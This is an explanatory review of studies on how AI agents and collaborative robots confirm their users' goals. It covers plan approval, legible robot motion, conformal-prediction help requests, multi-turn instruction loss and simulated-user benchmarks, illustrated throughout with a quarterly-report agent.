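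GPT-4.1's uncertainty was a poor guide to whether it had understood. It rose as instructions became vaguer, but barely changed when the researchers added similar-looking pieces to the board, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model often chose a similar piece with nearly as much confidence as it had had in the right one. An agent with this weakness would probably express doubt about "make it look nice" but not about "third quarter", which could mean the calendar or the fiscal quarter.

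The participants judged recordings, so they couldn't ask the model questions, and their choices had no consequences. The model was also wrong on most turns, which made suspicion more useful than it would be with a more accurate model. Even so, the results support describing the agent's choice precisely every time, because doing so didn't depend on the model detecting its own errors.

### Plans for approval

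A plan shows the user how the agent intends to work as well as what it intends to produce. This should give the user more chances to spot a misunderstanding, but in controlled studies people often approved plans that were wrong.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. Among participants who could read the plans but not edit them, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome.

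Other participants could edit the plans, and most did. Their edits slightly improved the worst plan, which had put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. But the edits made all three correct plans worse, and their average ratings fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Average quality across the six tasks fell slightly, and participants who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding.

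These results provide less evidence about goals than they seem to. The researchers rated all three flawed plans as covering what the task required, and the faults lay in how the steps translated into actions. A participant who checked whether the currency plan included both trades would have correctly concluded that it did. The study shows that ordinary users are poor at debugging an agent's procedure, but not whether they would notice a plan that aimed at the wrong thing, especially when the goal was their own rather than one the researchers had assigned.

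*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to make people read plans more critically. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgement, one group only had to click "Proceed", a second had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, a third had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a fourth had to do both exercises.

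Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance. In the raw results, people who looked for assumptions did significantly better than those who considered a failed step, but not significantly better than those who just clicked "Proceed". In an adjusted analysis, they did worse than the "Proceed" group. But that analysis also reverses the other main patterns in the raw results, including whether flawed or sound plans were harder to judge, which suggests that it may have counted wrong answers as right ones. In that case, it would favour the assumptions exercise. As published, the experiment doesn't establish that either exercise works better than just clicking "Proceed".

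Interviews with 12 other people suggest one reason plans go unchecked. They received the plan and the finished draft together. Only four read the plan first, while five started with the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference. When they went back to the plan's steps during the exercise, some found real problems. One realised the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material. People will probably read a plan more carefully if the agent sends it before there is a draft.

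People read plans when their task is to repair them. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to fix plans that could contain errors. Ten inspected each plan thoroughly before running it, while the others ran it early and based their changes on what failed. Participants carefully verified intermediate results early in a session, but later they accepted outputs that merely looked plausible. They were experienced users who described themselves as careful, and the whole study took each of them between 70 minutes and almost three hours, so a user who approves plans all day is unlikely to do better.

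The user of the report agent can judge some parts of a plan much more easily than others. They know which months the board expects, but probably not whether the agent should join two tables before or after removing duplicates. A plan for approval should therefore start with the few decisions that depend on what the user wants and put the procedure after them, for anyone who wants to read it.

### Partial results

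Seeing a partial result can help users discover what they want. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants changed their goals after seeing some or all of the agent's work. Five added to their requests, for example by choosing more dishes after seeing a menu, and three changed the format they had asked for. Asking at the start would not have revealed these preferences, because the users hadn't formed them yet.

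Seeing the work also helps people catch some errors that they would miss from messages alone. In the puzzle study, participants who could see the board accepted the fewest wrong moves, and a robot's first movements can similarly reveal its intention. But many errors are harder to see than a misplaced puzzle piece. In the aquarium task, 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer.

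*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied this problem with 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning one that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A quarterly report that covers the wrong months has a silent defect, since every total still adds up.

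One way to check understanding is to show the agent's assumptions alongside its result. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people finished answers from Magentic-UI to judge. For half of the answers, the interface added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to the evidence. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the lists and 73% without them, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the lists (4.8 out of 7 on average) than without them (3.6). The checklist may have contributed to this, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

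This result is discouraging for finding errors, but the study scored every answer against a single correct one. Three of the 12 participants disagreed with some of the listed assumptions and said they would have changed them if the task had been their own. An agent checking a goal needs that reaction, but the scoring couldn't count it. Participants also saw the lists only after the work was finished. The report agent could instead send an empty table with columns headed August, September and October before adding up any sales, and the user could tell in a few seconds whether those were the right months.

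## Robots that check understanding with people

A person who works beside a robot can watch its movements for evidence of what it has understood, whereas the user of the report agent sees nothing until a draft arrives. If someone asks for "the cup" and the robot's arm heads for the wrong one, they can say "no, the other one" before it gets there. Builders in Clark and Krych's Lego experiment gave their directors similar evidence by poising a block over a spot.

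A robot's mistakes can also cause physical damage. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone telling a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the robot picks the metal bowl, it could ruin the microwave or start a fire.

Most of the experiments below date from 2010 to 2015, when robots could handle only a narrow range of sentences. Their error rates are out of date, but the findings about how people reacted to the robots, and some of the methods, are probably less so.

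### Moving so that a person can see the goal

Robots usually plan their movements only to reach a goal without hitting anything. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) studied two alternatives that take an observer into account. Predictable motion matches what someone would expect if they already knew the goal. Legible motion helps someone who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

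The method assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. It works roughly like this:

1. The robot considers the goals an observer might think it has, such as a left cup and a right cup.
2. It works out how efficient the start of each possible path would look for each goal. A goal looks unlikely if the movement so far would be a long detour on the way to it.
3. It chooses a path that makes the wrong goals look unlikely as early as possible.

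Suppose the cups are 60 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. If the hand moves straight towards the left cup, then switching to the right cup halfway there would make the whole trip only 3 cm longer than going directly to the right cup. An observer could easily misjudge such a small difference. If the hand instead swings out to 12 cm left of centre by the halfway point, the detour for the right cup grows to almost 9 cm, while the detour for the left cup is only about 1.5 cm. The second path is less efficient, but it reveals the goal sooner.

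The experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa confirmed that predictable and legible motion can conflict. A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how surprising a robot's path could become and tested the results on novice users. The movements became significantly more legible within the limit, but beyond it they confused users and left them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

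Those studies examined how well people could read a robot's intention. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether being able to read it helped people work with the robot. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Purely functional motion could harm coordination, making the task less efficient and giving people a worse impression of the collaboration.

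Legible motion lets a person who is already watching check the robot's goal without spending time reading or answering anything. But the person can only tell goals apart if they would send the robot to different places. An arm that swings left shows which cup the robot has chosen, but not whether the robot will wash the cup or fill it.

### When a robot and a person see different things

A robot and a person in the same room may not perceive the same objects. *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, She and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem with 24 people and NAO, a small humanoid robot. Each person sat at a table with ten everyday objects and had a sheet with secret names for six of them, such as "Bill" for the green cup. They had to teach the robot which name belonged to which object.

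The researchers made the robot fail to recognise 10% or 30% of the objects in some tasks and 60% or 90% in others. The robot kept one record of the objects the person had mentioned and another of what its camera detected, then looked for the best match between them. It stored a name only after the person had confirmed it.

Chai and colleagues also varied how the robot replied. In half of the tasks, it only accepted or rejected what the person had said, with replies such as "Got it". In the other half, it also described what it saw, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". When someone asked about a blue can that the robot couldn't identify, it could reply that it saw an unknown blue object and ask whether that was the can.

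Each person did four tasks. A task ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot had learned nothing new for three minutes. People whose tasks ended the second way then repeated them while a researcher secretly corrected the robot's language processing. The table's average number of correct names covers only tasks that people believed they had completed.

| Objects the robot recognised | Robot's replies | Tasks people believed complete | Correct names out of six | Correct names in repeated tasks |
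|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Brief | 17 of 24 | 3.47 | 4.75 |
| Most | With descriptions | 6 of 24 | 3.67 | 4.36 |
| Few | Brief | 14 of 24 | 2.36 | 3.25 |
| Few | With descriptions | 6 of 24 | 3.67 | 4.50 |

People often thought they had finished when they hadn't. In the 43 first-round tasks they believed were complete, the robot had correctly learned an average of just over three of the six names. Brief replies made people much more likely to believe they had succeeded, but not more likely to be right.

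Chai and colleagues conclude that a robot should make the extra effort to tell its partner what it perceives. The repeated tasks support this best. These descriptions improved the robot's score when it recognised few objects, but made little difference when it recognised most. An agent that shares most of its user's background knowledge could therefore use brief confirmations, but one new to a company should explain in detail what it has understood.

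The drop in completed tasks is harder to interpret because the descriptions may have revealed misunderstandings that "Got it" would have hidden, but they also led the robot's own software to make more errors. When the robot recognised few objects, its accuracy in working out whether a phrase referred to something already mentioned was 74% with brief replies and 61% with descriptions. Some people probably failed to finish because the robot lost track of the conversation.

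A current language model would make far fewer errors of that kind, but better language ability doesn't remove differences in perception. GPT-5 and its human partners still had trouble with tangrams in 2025, apparently because they saw the figures differently.

When a person and a robot perceive a scene differently, it also helps to identify an object in stages. One of Chai's participants asked whether the robot could see a car, waited for a "yes", and then asked about the can behind it. *Collaborative Models for Referring Expression Generation in Situated Dialogue* (Fang, Doering and Chai, 2014) presents models that describe objects in several short steps this way. One outperformed earlier single-description models by 6 percentage points, and another, which also used feedback from the listener, outperformed them by 21 points.

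### Wording a request for help

A robot that gets stuck has to make a person understand what it needs. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of robots that assembled a small IKEA table. The job had 48 steps and took about ten minutes without failures, but something went wrong roughly every two minutes. For example, a table leg might slip out of a gripper or lie out of reach.

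Their method has four steps:

1. Before and after each action, the robot compares the state of the parts with the state its plan requires. A mismatch counts as a failure.
2. It works out what a person could do to fix the failure, such as handing it a particular leg.
3. It generates possible requests from a small grammar.
4. It estimates how likely a listener is to interpret each request correctly, and says the one with the best chance.

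Tellex and colleagues called this "inverse semantics" because it reverses a program that they had used to interpret people's commands. That program scores how well a sentence fits an action. The new method uses those scores to predict what a listener would do:

chance of the right action = fit with the right action ÷ total fit with all possible actions

Suppose the robot needs the white leg on the black table, and there is another white leg on the floor. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

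| Request | Fit with the leg on the table | Fit with the leg on the floor | Chance of getting the right leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |

The robot chooses the second request because it considers how the listener might misread each one. If it looked only for the sentence with the best fit, it would choose the first, because every extra phrase can only lower the score.

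Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online with 20 situations. People saw a picture of the scene, read a request, and picked which of five videos showed what the robot was asking for. They chose correctly 21% of the time when the request was just "Help me", about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 47% with fixed templates such as "Please hand me part 2", 52% with the best-fitting sentence, and 64% with inverse semantics. It reached 94% with requests written by the researchers, so the robot's requests were still much less clear than a person's. For instance, many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

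In a second study, 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped the robots when asked. Half heard only "Please help me", while the other half heard specific requests generated by inverse semantics. The specific requests raised the share of error-free help from 57% to 78%. People also eventually satisfied 80% of the specific requests, compared with 70% of the vague ones, but this difference could be chance, partly because people could try several things within the 60-second limit. The study did not test template requests, so it shows that specific requests work better than vague ones, but it does not show that modelling the listener is necessary in person.

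Some participants answered the robots with questions of their own, which the robots couldn't handle. A robot with a current language model could probably reply, so its first request wouldn't have to be perfect. An agent could still benefit from the method's main idea by listing the ways its user might read a question before sending it. If the agent asks "Should I use the final figures?" meaning the closed ledger, and the user thinks it means last year's audited accounts, a "yes" would create a misunderstanding.

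### Asking when more than one action is plausible

KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues developed, decides when a robot should ask. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers. The set contains the correct answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. The robot uses it as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the person's instruction, then writes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
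2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives each option a score.
3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks the person to choose among those that remain.

The threshold comes from examples for which the researchers already know the right action. Suppose they have nine examples, and the model gave the right action these scores:

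0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

To include the right action at least 80% of the time, they multiply 0.8 by one more than the number of examples, which gives 8. The threshold is then the eighth-highest score, 0.30. (If the result weren't a whole number, they would round it up.)

Now the robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.35, and the other three options 0.05 each. Both bowls reach the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the scores had been 0.75 for plastic and 0.15 for metal, it would have used the plastic bowl without asking. With a target of 90% instead of 80%, the threshold would drop to the ninth score, 0.10, and the robot would ask even with those scores, because both bowls would pass.

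Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. For multi-step tasks, they set the threshold using the lowest score the right action received at any step, so that the target applies to the whole sequence. They also adjusted the threshold so that, with 99% probability, one set of examples would be enough to meet the target in all later use.

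The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- **The new situations come from the same distribution as the examples.** A robot that learned its threshold in an office kitchen may need a new one in a family home.
- **The person answers correctly.** They pick the right action whenever it is in the set, and supply it themselves if the right option is "not listed".
- **The description includes everything relevant.** If the camera misses the metal bowl, the model can't consider it.
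- **The robot can carry out the action.** Choosing the right bowl doesn't help if the robot drops it.

The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters whatever they stood for, the system still met its target by asking for help more often, in 86% of cases compared with 67% for PaLM 2. This tolerance for inaccurate scores is an advantage over a fixed confidence threshold, since language models are often overconfident about unclear requests.

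But the target is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks. Suppose a robot with an 80% target asks in 60% of situations and always chooses the right action after asking. It could be wrong in half of the other 40%, when it acts without asking, and still meet the target. To know how far to trust the robot when it doesn't ask, a user would need the error rate for those situations separately.

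The table gives results from two experiments with physical robots. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's preferences but knew only some of them. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Experiment | Target | Right plan without help | Right plan with KnowNo | Task completed with KnowNo | Trials in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 41% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
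| Office kitchen | 85% | 62% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its target for plans in both the food and kitchen trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than the target because it couldn't always carry out a correct plan. A simpler method, which added options until their combined score passed a threshold, needed help in 100% of the food trials and 81% of the kitchen trials to choose equally good plans.

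The robot still asked for help often. In the kitchen, it did so in 67 of every 100 trials and got 25 more plans right than it would have without help, or about 2.7 requests for each mistake avoided. By the rule that weighs a question's benefit against its burden, this is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least 2.7 times as bad as a question. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave is surely that bad, but putting an apple in the wrong bin may not be. KnowNo gives all mistakes the same weight, so a developer who wanted more caution in tasks involving heat would have to set a stricter target for them.

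Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always helped faithfully, and they left human error to future work. Their experiments therefore show how often the robot needed an answer, but not how patient or accurate people would be if a robot asked them a question in nine tasks out of ten.

### How people respond to a robot's questions

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) examined how people react to a robot's constant questions. In the study, 24 people used coloured paper shapes to teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of any square. People arranged two shapes and told Simon whether the result was a house. They could also test Simon by asking it whether an arrangement was a house.

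Each person taught one concept in each of four modes:

- Simon never asked questions.
- Simon made a request after every example, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?"
- Simon made a request only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing.
- Simon made a request only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

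Simon looked for the arrangement that would most evenly divide the concepts that still fitted the examples. If eight concepts remained, and a new arrangement would be a house under four of them, either answer would rule out half.

When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. Simon learned significantly better in all three modes with questions, and those three didn't differ significantly from each other. People also found Simon more intelligent and enjoyed the teaching more when it asked questions.

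Simon's questions also affected how much people thought it had learned. When it asked none, they overestimated its accuracy, which can lead a teacher to stop too early. When it asked questions, they underestimated its accuracy and often kept teaching after it had learned the concept, so the questions didn't save any time.

People disagreed about the mode in which the robot, Simon, asked questions constantly. One person found it "really easy because I didn't have to think", but others felt bombarded or said they had become peripheral. When Cakmak and colleagues asked people to choose between the two modes with fewer questions, two-thirds preferred to decide when Simon could ask. The rest liked not having to prompt it.

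Surprisingly, people answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than in the other two modes, possibly because more of its questions in those modes were useless. Simon could only ask for one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes had to request a useless intermediate change, and people often noticed and ignored these requests. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that useless questions can also make people less willing to answer good ones.

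Some of the improvement with questions could have come from practice or an easier concept, because everyone taught without questions first and each mode always used the same concept. An agent can't rely only on the most popular mode, in which the teacher invites questions. Some teachers forgot to invite them, and the report agent's user, who thinks "third quarter" is clear, would have no reason to.

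Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared different kinds of question. They first had 12 people learn four tasks from videos and ask an experimenter about them. One task was an abstract version of sandwich-making that used coloured circles. Each person asked about 41 questions in roughly 25 minutes. Of these, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top circle had to be green, 14% were about whether an action was correct, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Most questions (81%) could be answered with yes or no.

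People often used objects or gestures to clarify their questions. One person held a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same when asking about details that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of a bottle.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour cola. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions. The table gives the average time in seconds to ask and answer each kind of question.

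| Kind of question | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who thought it smartest | People who thought it easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action right? | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Show me | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Does this feature matter? | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

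People clearly thought the questions about features were the smartest, but the differences in how easy they found the questions weren't statistically significant. Each kind of question was used with only one skill, so the skills may explain some of the differences. Five of the 18 people had trouble understanding at least one question about a feature, which the experimenter had to repeat.

Yes-or-no questions were quick to answer, but they sometimes lost information. One person said "yes" to Simon and mentioned only in the survey afterwards that the action would work just for a full box of cereal. Another said the right height for pouring depended on the situation. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes". A current language model can easily interpret such answers, but only if the person gives them.

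In the first experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had told people not to ask what the tasks were for, because they thought it would be impossible to explain a purpose to a robot. The 82% figure therefore reflects what people ask when they can't ask about the goal itself. A robot with a current language model could use such an explanation. For example, if it knew that the cereal was for a toddler, it could work out that it should pour a small portion.

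## Using the answer and repairing misunderstandings

An answer can still leave an agent with the wrong goal, as when one of Simon's teachers said "yes" but meant only a full box of cereal. Suppose the report agent has drafted tables for July to September when it asks which months to cover and whether to subtract refunds. If the user replies "August to October", the agent still doesn't know whether to subtract refunds, and it shouldn't treat the lack of an answer as approval of its guess.

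The user might instead reply "same as usual", believing that earlier reports followed the fiscal year, when the last one covered April to June. The agent should point out the conflict and ask again, because silently choosing either reading would hide it. The user may also not have decided whether to subtract refunds, or may never have thought about them before the agent asked. Repeating the question won't help, but the agent could show what the choice affects, for example that the product the board may drop falls from fourth place to last once refunds are subtracted. Before acting on any reply, the agent must confirm that the reply comes from its user, and not from text in a file or web page the agent has opened.

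Once the agent has the right months, it has to find everything it based on the wrong ones. The comparison column should now show May to July, foreign sales need the exchange rate for 31 October, and the summary may still mention a strong July. The template and the list of products can stay. If the agent has already sent the draft to someone, it can't undo that, so it should tell the user which people have the wrong version.

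The user also needs to see that the correction took effect. Three of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see more clearly what had changed from the agent's previous plan. The report agent could write, "The report now covers August to October. I rebuilt both tables and rewrote the summary's second sentence. Refunds are still included, but you haven't confirmed that they should be." If it wrote only "Fixed", the user would have to compare two drafts to find out what had changed.

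### When people say only that a plan is wrong

Users don't always say what the mistake is. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. The person it works for, called the operator, knows facts that the records lack, such as "vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00". The agent can ask questions, submit a plan, and revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it.

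An optimisation program calculates how much each missing fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of a fact is then:

regret = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Suppose the shortest route is 100 km but gets vehicle 1 back too late, and the best route that meets the deadline is 120 km. The short route has a loss of 1 if the deadline is real. The longer route has a loss of 0.2 if there is no deadline and 0 if there is, so the regret is 0.2. A fact can also affect the result without affecting the decision. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about that price has no value.

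Many of the important facts have an irrelevant twin, a similar fact that concerns another object and doesn't change the best plan. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about the important facts and skip the twins. The table shows results for four models tested with a simulated operator.

| Model | Questions per task | Important facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
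|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 58% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. The three models that regularly asked questions learned important facts only slightly more often than twins. Asking more questions didn't necessarily make them better targeted. On 17 of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

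Having a plan rejected helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had hardly asked anything. Its average loss fell from 0.98 on its first plan to 0.62 on its last. Tang and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan and use its last plan to measure how well it recovers. This distinction also matters for the report agent, because a user may have to read two wrong drafts before getting a correct one.

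To see how people reply, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary language model playing the operator left the fact out only 7% of the time. The participants weren't experts in the tasks. They worked from notes, and the screen could show them that a plan failed, so some may have known it was wrong without knowing why. A real dispatcher would probably know the reason more often, but might be too rushed to give it.

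People tend to use the most specific repair request they can, and the agent should too. If the report agent's user writes "this isn't right", the agent should suggest what might be wrong. It could ask, "Is it the months, the refunds, or something else?" Its list of unconfirmed assumptions is a good source of suggestions, provided the assumptions that would change the report most come first.

### Simulated users who answer too well

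Many of the experiments in earlier sections used simulated users who were far more helpful than these participants. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent that asked a question got back exactly the text the researchers had removed from the request. The simulated user in one test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a precise intended meaning and either answered in one sentence or said "That is irrelevant." HiL-Bench's simulated colleague was just as reliable. Such tests can show whether an agent notices a gap and asks about it, but they show little about whether it could get the same fact from someone who answers half the question, or repair a plan after a "no" with no explanation.

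*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. They also often rated the agent more generously than people did.

These benchmarks can make agents look either better or worse than they are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overstated how well agents did with these people on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were least like speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a benchmark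 may predict some people's experience less accurately than others'.

In Ask2Decide, the same agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% with the ordinary simulated operator. After revisions, the figures were 8% and 6%. The people's vaguer rejections evidently did little harm to the final plans, perhaps because the agent had three attempts and up to 15 replies. Vague rejections would probably matter more in a test that allowed only one correction or counted the user's time.

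Tang and colleagues then built a more realistic operator called CalOp. Before each reply, a program sets how the operator reacts to a plan and how much it reveals, at rates taken from the human sessions. A language model then picks the relevant facts and writes the message. CalOp left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate. On 24 of the tasks, unworkable first plans rose only from 14 to 16 with CalOp, but fell to one or two when the agent had every fact at the start. The main finding, that agents fail to obtain the facts they need, therefore doesn't depend on the choice of operator, though small differences between agents might.

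### When the request arrives in pieces

Even accurate answers can cause trouble if they come one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One maths problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and the user later mentioned that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

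When the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average than with the original instruction. They kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces in a single message, so the loss came from the multiple turns, not the rewording. The models' best attempts got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers when new information arrived.

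When the user restated all their information at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for the original instruction. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model consolidate what they have said, then start a new conversation with that summary. This works, but it leaves the user to repair the agent's confusion.

Newer models still show the problem, though less severely. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the test with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered the score by 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss when models could look up documents. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in that study, but its answers got significantly worse in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset.

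Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies caused its failures. They kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Removing the old replies helped most when the model had to choose software commands. It usually hurt when the model was writing code, presumably because the earlier drafts contained useful work.

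They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the effect, because trying many replacements gives many chances of a lucky improvement. In a fairer comparison with rerunning a small model, 57 of 219 replacements helped and 35 did harm.

After a correction, the report agent could therefore keep too much or delete too much. If its July-to-September table stays in the conversation, it may reuse those figures in the summary. If it deletes everything, it loses the list of cancelled orders it spent half an hour checking. It would do better to mark the old table as superseded and keep the work that didn't depend on the months.

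### When the goal itself changes

The users in Laban's earlier study knew what they wanted but revealed it slowly. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) adds users who change their minds. Its simulated user can add a detail, revise one, or switch to a related task. Every conversation ends with a request from an existing benchmark, so the researchers can check the final answer automatically. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy.

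| What happened in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request at the start | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details added later | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details revised | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 88% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Two of each | 81% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Tack and colleagues conclude that switching tasks is consistently the hardest change. That holds for maths and database queries, but in web research GPT-5.5's performance fell far more when details arrived late than when the task switched. Each column of results covers only 50 to 200 problems, so smaller differences could be due to chance. Revising a detail did surprisingly little harm, which is encouraging for a user who only needs to correct the months.

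In a separate check on the maths problems, GPT-5.1 correctly described the user's current goal 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches. Models can also identify the current goal and still fail to act on it. When the researchers restated the correct goal at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with two switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%. An agent could write its own restatement whenever the goal changes, and the user could correct any mistakes in it.

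### Corrections in real coding sessions

Recorded sessions show what real users objected to, but researchers can't simply replay the messages to a new agent. A message like "Don't commit that yet" may not fit what the new agent has done. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by turning 109 of 11,260 recorded coding sessions into tasks with a simulated user. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message based on what the original user said and when.

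Wu and colleagues count each explicit correction as 1 and each gentler nudge as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks (63%) and needed the least correction, though still 1.38 per task. MiniMax-2.7 solved the fewest (40%) and needed 2.17. Across the seven models, success and correction correlated at −0.92. Some of that correlation is inevitable, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The count also includes corrections of ordinary bugs, so it doesn't measure how often an agent misunderstood the goal.

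Four people who compared simulated and real conversations picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to chance. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) found a weakness this test had missed: in 96% of their replays with SWE-Together's simulated user, the simulated user let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. A passive "continue" sounds human, so people judging realism may not notice that the user should have objected.

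SWE-WhatIf models why the user stepped in. It extracts from each recording the results the user wanted, how they judged those results, and what prompted each request. The simulated user then applies these reasons to whatever the new agent does. Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 sessions by comparing an agent told to repeat actions the real user had objected to with one told to avoid them. With SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, the agent told to avoid those actions won 66% of comparisons. With three other simulated-user designs, it won between 51% and 56%, which was not clearly better than chance.

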